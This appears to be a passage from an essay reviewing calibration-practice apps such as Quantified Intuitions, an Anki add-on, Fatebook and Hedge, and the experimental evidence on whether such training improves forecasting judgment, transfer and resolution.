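When Quantified Intuitions launched, one commenter wanted a phone app to use in spare moments and doubted that they would remember to visit a website. Sage's next tool partly solved this by adding calibration practice to Anki, a flashcard program that many people already use regularly. Anki shows each card again after a delay that depends on how well you remembered it. Hillebrandt had suggested something similar for the calibration game, with the worst misses coming back soonest. Sage preferred to keep that game free of repeats and built an Anki add-on instead. *Anki with Uncertainty* (Binksmith, 2023) describes the add-on as "pretty experimental".

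The add-on works with any numerical flashcard. Each time a card comes up, the user gives a range at a confidence level chosen at random from 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. This is an improvement on letting users set the level, because they can't rely on one habitual width and have to learn how a 50% range differs from a 90% one.

However, flashcards distort calibration results as you learn the answers. Once you are 95% sure that the answer on a card is 8,849, you can't give an honest 50% range, because any range that includes 8,849 has at least a 95% chance of being right and any range that excludes it has at most a 5% chance. Your results will look more and more underconfident, even if your judgment is fine. The add-on is most useful for numbers you only half remember. One user planned to add it to every deck they had, but when somebody asked two months later how that had gone, the thread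 shows no answer.

### What Sage still maintains

It is hard to tell how many people have used Quantified Intuitions. The launch post had 86 points on the EA Forum and 28 on LessWrong, according to the links under *Introducing Pastcasting*, but these points come from readers' votes and don't measure how many people played. Open Philanthropy's *Sage Software Tools for Forecasting* records a grant of $550,000 to develop and maintain tools like Quantified Intuitions and Fatebook, Sage's website for recording predictions.

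Sage now seems to put most of its effort into other projects. In October 2023 it started AI Digest, a website that explains AI through interactive demonstrations. Its fundraising page, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village* (2025), lists a team of three for the project. The director, Adam Binks, "helps maintain" Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions alongside other work, while a separate team was exploring new AI products to help people reason. AI Digest also runs AI Village, in which AI agents work on shared goals in public. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that AI Village has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day.

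Sage's donation page, *Sage Future*, still lists Quantified Intuitions among its projects, and in January 2026 Luise recommended the Estimation Game as an excellent tool. Sage therefore appears to be keeping the site running more than developing it.

### Drills by volunteers

Most of the smaller drills had no organization behind them. The LessWrong list has 15 entries, two of them links to Internet Archive copies, and its compiler warns that many are old and unmaintained. The compiler also found that some of the best were the hardest to find. Some drills never told players which answers they had got wrong. This is a serious fault because the wrong answers players gave with 95% confidence are the ones they most need to look up.

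The compiler suggested that apps should tell players they are over- or underconfident only when a result is more than one standard deviation from perfect calibration. The idea is good, but the threshold is too low. For 25 answers at 70%, one standard deviation is about 9 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated player would get a false warning 38% of the time. Two standard deviations would reduce that to about 3%.

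People are still making new drills. One developer recently used the comments on the list to introduce Hedge, an iPhone app with five true/false questions a day. Each answer earns up to 20 points, based on squared error. The scoring rule is proper, but it can give a respectable-looking score to someone who knows nothing. A 50% answer always earns 15 points, so that person can score 75 out of 100 every day, while a player who says 90% and is right 90% of the time averages only 91. The developer had hoped that language models would make questions easy to produce, but the models kept generating questions on the same themes. The developer had rejected 495 of the 1,563 questions in the database.

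Luise designed the game Calibrate to make practice more fun by giving it a plot, in which players try to get rich by investing in a calibrated way. The game takes about 30 minutes on a desktop computer. Luise made it mostly for computer science students and warns that others may find it hard to get high scores. In a test on 11 players, the results looked, at a glance, similar to those of much longer training, though players did worse on ranges than on multiple-choice questions. Luise calls the analysis "very low-powered", and with such a small sample and no untrained group for comparison, the test can't show how much of the players' calibration came from the game.

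### Drills and trackers

All these tools are drills, in which somebody else supplies the questions and the answers already exist. A prediction tracker instead records forecasts about the user's own life or work. Sage announced one such tracker in *Fatebook* (2023). You might type "Will I finish the draft by Friday?" and enter 70%. An email later reminds you to mark the question yes, no or ambiguous. Fatebook then updates your calibration chart and your Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities you gave and what happened. Predictions are private unless you share them. A volunteer has since made an Android version, described in *New unofficial Fatebook Android app*.

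Trackers cover the subjects where people most need good judgment, but they collect data slowly. Someone who makes ten predictions a week, spread evenly over six confidence levels, needs 15 weeks to collect 25 at each level. A player can answer 150 trivia questions, the same total, in an evening. Tracker users also choose their own questions and judge the results themselves, so they can fill their records with easy predictions or score doubtful ones in their own favor.

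It is still essential to write the number down beforehand. The developer of a commercial tracker explains in *Grading your own predictions* that once you know how a decision turned out, your memory of how sure you were shifts toward the outcome.

Predictions about yourself can also change what you do. *Sharpening Your Map* introduces an Android tracker called Calibrate, which is unrelated to Luise's game of the same name. Its developer found that giving a low probability to starting a tedious chore felt like defeat, so the developer would enter a high one and then feel compelled to do the chore. This may help get chores done, but the prediction then measures willpower as well as judgment. Trivia avoids this problem because nothing you enter can affect the answer. *Predict*, another Android tracker, uses the Credence Calibration Game's score, and its developer lists trivia questions as a possible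 feature for users who have no prediction of their own to make.

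## Does practising with these apps improve judgment?

Practice might make people better calibrated on the kind of question they practise, and the gain might carry over to other subjects, which psychologists call transfer. People might also learn to tell which of their answers are right instead of just lowering every credence, and this would raise their resolution. The evidence for better calibration on practised questions is mixed but fairly encouraging. The evidence for transfer and better resolution is much weaker.

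### Practice on one kind of question

In the classic experiment, *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 two-choice general knowledge questions. After each session, the researchers showed each person a calibration curve and several scores and discussed them for 5 to 10 minutes. Psychologists call this performance feedback because it compares your credences with your success rate, whereas outcome feedback only tells you whether each answer was right. Calibration clearly improved, and most of the gain seems to have come from the first session. That is encouraging for apps, since a keen user can answer 200 questions in an evening, but the user has nobody to discuss the results with.

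Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested something much closer to an app. In two experiments, 610 and 871 participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group got no feedback. Another learned after each answer whether it was right, and after each block of questions what percentage they had got right. A third group got the same feedback plus a score for each answer and a report after each block on whether they were over- or underconfident. The scores followed the Practical rule, which Calibrate Your Judgment uses for choice questions. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. If the groups were about equal in size, the experiments would probably have detected an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely.

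This is the best evidence on whether people learn anything from the app's score alone, and it counts against Greenberg's hope that an intuitive score would make learning easier. It also counts against the Credence Calibration Game, which scores two-choice questions the same way except for the units. But the study tested only part of the app. Participants answered one type of question, about one subject, and never gave a range. Their practice was presumably short too, since Martin and Mandel present the method as an alternative to intensive training. Someone who spends several hours on Calibrate Your Judgment also sees a calibration curve built from hundreds of answers.

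Automated training can improve calibration. In *Automated calibration training for forecasters*, Stone, Luu and colleagues (2023) gave people individual performance feedback by computer while they predicted baseball games or whether players would go bust in a version of blackjack. In both experiments, the trained people became less confident than an untrained control group. In the blackjack experiment, the training also reduced their overconfidence and improved their calibration. Perhaps the people comparing cities were less overconfident to begin with.

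### Better judgment or more caution?

Lowering confidence improves calibration only in people who were overconfident. Suppose training teaches people to lower every credence by 10 percentage points. On a hard quiz where they used to say 80% and be right 70% of the time, they become perfectly calibrated. On an easy quiz where they used to say 80% and be right 90% of the time, their error doubles from 10 points to 20. Their resolution doesn't change on either quiz, because the answers they trust most are the same ones as before.

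Something like this seems to have happened to 70 Canadian intelligence analysts who took Doug Hubbard's commercial course, the one that had impressed Open Philanthropy. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested them on city populations before and after the course. Each test had 20 true/false comparisons and 20 questions asking for a 90% range. The course takes three to four hours and combines videos, quizzes and both kinds of feedback. It also teaches the imaginary bets described earlier and a "premortem", in which you assume your answer is wrong and explain why.

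The analysts' ranges had been much too narrow, and they improved by more than one standard deviation on average. On the true/false questions, however, the analysts started out underconfident, and the course made them more so. They got 80% of these questions right before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Since their underconfidence grew despite this drop, their average confidence must have fallen by more than four points. Testing only one type of question would have made the course look either very successful or harmful, depending on the type.

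Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts more cautious, because better insight into their own knowledge should have raised their confidence where it was too low. They also point out that the analysts who improved most on ranges were not the ones who improved most on true/false questions. If both gains came from one skill, you might expect the same analysts to improve most on both. But with 20 questions per test, luck alone typically moves a person's success rate on the true/false questions by about 9 percentage points, and the change between two tests is noisier still, which could hide a real connection. The study also had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effects of the course from those of taking a similar test twice.

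The course's content may explain the shift. It tells trainees that most people are overconfident, advises them to start with extremely wide ranges, and has them look for reasons they are wrong but not for reasons they are right. An app's calibration curve, by contrast, shows underconfidence as clearly as overconfidence. But the Distance rule in Calibrate Your Judgment rewards ranges that are too wide, so it pushes players toward underconfidence, as the course does.

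Older experiments also suggest that calibration and resolution need different kinds of training. In *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, Stone and Opel (2000) had people answer questions about art history. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve resolution, while teaching people about art history improved resolution but made them more overconfident. Stone and Opel also describe an experiment by Benson and Önkal in which people predicted football games. Feedback on calibration improved their calibration, but feedback on resolution didn't improve either skill. This makes sense, because people can learn that their credences don't separate winners from losers without learning how to predict which team will win.

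In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They practiced on 100 cells, seeing an AI system's judgment after each of their own, and later judged new cells without it. The AI was correct about 94% of the time. One group saw its judgments as cautious probabilities, another as confident probabilities that matched its real accuracy, and a third as yes-or-no answers. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, and their calibration error fell by about a third. They had picked up the AI's general level of caution but hadn't learned which cells to be less sure about, and they were no better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. The test came in the same session as the practice, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

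Training can also correct underconfidence. In the two experiments of *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people predicted how well they would remember things and then got feedback. They became less underconfident and made better choices about when to set themselves reminders. Making predictions without feedback didn't significantly reduce the bias. So feedback can change what people do as well as how confident they are, at least when the decision depends on the ability they have been judging.

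The difficulty of an app's questions affects whether players appear overconfident or underconfident. Stone and Opel report that people tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50% to 70% of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80% to 100% of the time. A player who practises on very hard trivia may learn to distrust all their answers, including those about their own job.

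### Does trivia help with anything else?

One objection to these apps is that trivia has little to do with real decisions. Suppose you are thinking of retraining for a difficult career. An honest 90% range for how it will turn out might stretch from years wasted to the best decision of your life, which doesn't help you decide. A credence in a specific outcome could still be useful. You might decide differently if you had a 10% chance of finding work in the field within three years than if you had a 40% chance.

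It is harder to say whether practising on questions about postmasters general would make that 10% or 40% more accurate. Critch hoped it would, because the same feelings of sureness arise in every subject. An EA Forum user asked in *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?* whether any published study showed that trivia practice improves serious forecasts, but evidence was hard to find. The user had already asked Hubbard, who recommended his own book, a Wikipedia page and the book *Superforecasting*. The user complained that the first two cited hardly any research.

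One study has since tested the idea directly. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) ran a forecasting tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of generic training with the more challenging version of an app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training wasn't about football, so this is the result that supporters of such apps would hope for. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it only a "proof of concept" because the effect was modest and no earlier study had found anything similar.

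The paper's abstract doesn't name the app or its scoring rule. Martin and Mandel mention earlier positive results with the Practical rule, and the paper's result could be one of them, but that is not enough evidence to attribute the gain to Calibrate Your Judgment.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad groups by characteristics such as age or experience, compares trained and untrained people within each group, and drops anyone without a counterpart. This keeps recorded differences between students from being mistaken for an effect of the training, but it can't account for unrecorded ones, such as how much a student cared about the tournament.

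Everyone in a tournament like this also predicts the same games, so luck in the results affects all their scores. If every favorite had a 70% chance of winning, the share that won over 52 games could easily be 64% or 76% by luck. In a season with many upsets, students who had merely become more cautious would score better than their classmates, and in a season with few upsets they might score worse. Solving this problem would require more games, because any additional students would be predicting the same ones.

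### The dispute over transfer

The strongest claim for transfer comes from laboratory tasks. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions of 270 judgments, one group earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, under a proper scoring rule based on squared error. The other group earned points for coping with harder images. The first group became better calibrated and, unlike Hubbard's analysts, more confident. They also improved on a memory task they hadn't practised. Carpenter and colleagues connect this with the idea that the brain measures confidence in a "common currency" across tasks, which is close to Critch's argument.

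However, the rating scale offers a simpler explanation. The scoring rule treated the four ratings as credences of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. With two images to choose from, a guess is right half the time, so a rating of 1 or 2 can't score better on average than a 3 unless you think you are probably wrong. People who worked this out could raise their scores by using only ratings of 3 and 4. The same strategy would work on the memory task, and the control group had no reason to discover it.

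Carpenter and colleagues accept that the early rise in confidence may have been a strategy of this kind. They reply that the trained group's confidence also became a better guide to which answers were right, and their simulations suggest that a general rise in confidence wouldn't cause this. But that improvement was on the brightness task, and their evidence on whether it carried over to memory was inconclusive.

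*Role of feedback on metacognitive training*, by de Gardelle, Faivre and colleagues, then challenged the experiment itself, arguing that inconsistent instructions and problems with the rewards were enough to explain the findings. After correcting both problems, Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2021) found moderate evidence that the training had no effect, and in *Metacognitive Improvement* they called earlier claims of success "premature". Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had reported in 1980 that their training worked well on the questions people practiced but "did not always generalize". On current evidence, transfer to other tasks is possible but can't be relied on.

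The short courses that have improved serious forecasts teach forecasting directly. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a module of less than an hour on avoiding common reasoning errors. Over four years of tournaments on world politics, it improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to either about 30 minutes of training or popular articles about forecasting that contained no tips. Afterward, the trained forecasters were more accurate by just over half a standard deviation. Neither experiment shows that trivia practice would have the same effect, but both suggest that people who want to forecast politics would benefit from spending an hour learning about forecasting.

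### What a player's own record can show

No large experiment has tested whether the apps work, so many players judge them by their own calibration curves. Olli Järviniemi, for example, concluded from practice on two apps that learning to be calibrated is "not that hard".

Järviniemi's result at 80% confidence, 75% right out of 63 answers, is compatible with good calibration, but it is also compatible with considerable overconfidence. If each of the 63 answers really had an 80% chance of being right, the standard error of the result would be

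√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 63) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated player would miss 80% by more than that about a third of the time, so a result of 75% is unremarkable. But a player who was really right only 70% of the time when saying 80% could also easily get 75% of 63 answers right. To bring the standard error down to 2.5 points, so that a 5-point error would start to stand out, a player needs 256 answers at 80% alone. That is about as many as Järviniemi gave on each app at all levels put together.

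Hubbard's course has the same problem. Trainees count as not yet calibrated if their expected number of right answers on 20 true/false questions differs from the actual number by more than two. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% confident in every answer would fail this test about 19% of the time.

Järviniemi may have learned more from everyday predictions than from trivia. Of ten predictions Järviniemi made with two-thirds confidence, three came true. Järviniemi calculated that a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly only 2% of the time. This figure exaggerates how surprising the result was, because Järviniemi found it by looking through results at many percentages, and one of them was bound to look worst. But for many of the ten predictions, Järviniemi had been unable to think the situation through and had turned a gut feeling into "two thirds". Critch hoped players would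 learn to correct this kind of link between a feeling and a number. Järviniemi noticed it in predictions about daily life, after answering some 500 trivia questions. Together with Järviniemi's impression of being less calibrated in each new subject, this suggests that people need to practice on the kinds of judgment they want to improve.

### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

If the app has improved judgment at Open Philanthropy, staff forecasts about grants should show it. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated at most confidence levels. Events given a chance above 90% happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. One reader pointed out that the smaller errors at several other levels also leaned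 toward overconfidence, and Prieto agreed that further checks supported this.

The average Brier score was 0.217. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Prieto attributes this modest result to low resolution. Staff typically spent seconds or minutes on a forecast, and Muehlhauser suspected that people can become calibrated through training and reflection, but that resolution requires researching the specific question. The experiments on feedback are consistent with his view.

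None of this shows that the app improved anyone's judgment. The review doesn't compare staff who used it with staff who didn't, or forecasts from before and after they practised. Some of the predictions were made before the app came out, including one about what a grantee would achieve by January 2018, 11 months before the app's release. Staff also had a dashboard showing how well calibrated their real forecasts were, which might have helped more than practising on trivia. The people who made the predictions usually scored them too, so they could have judged unclear cases in their own favour. About 600 predictions that were ready to be scored hadn't been.

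For comparison, Prieto notes that untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament team, had a Brier score of about 0.21. Those participants answered different questions and could update their forecasts, so their score doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's training failed either. Open Philanthropy could have tested the training by giving the app to a randomly chosen half of its staff and comparing their later forecasts with everyone else's.
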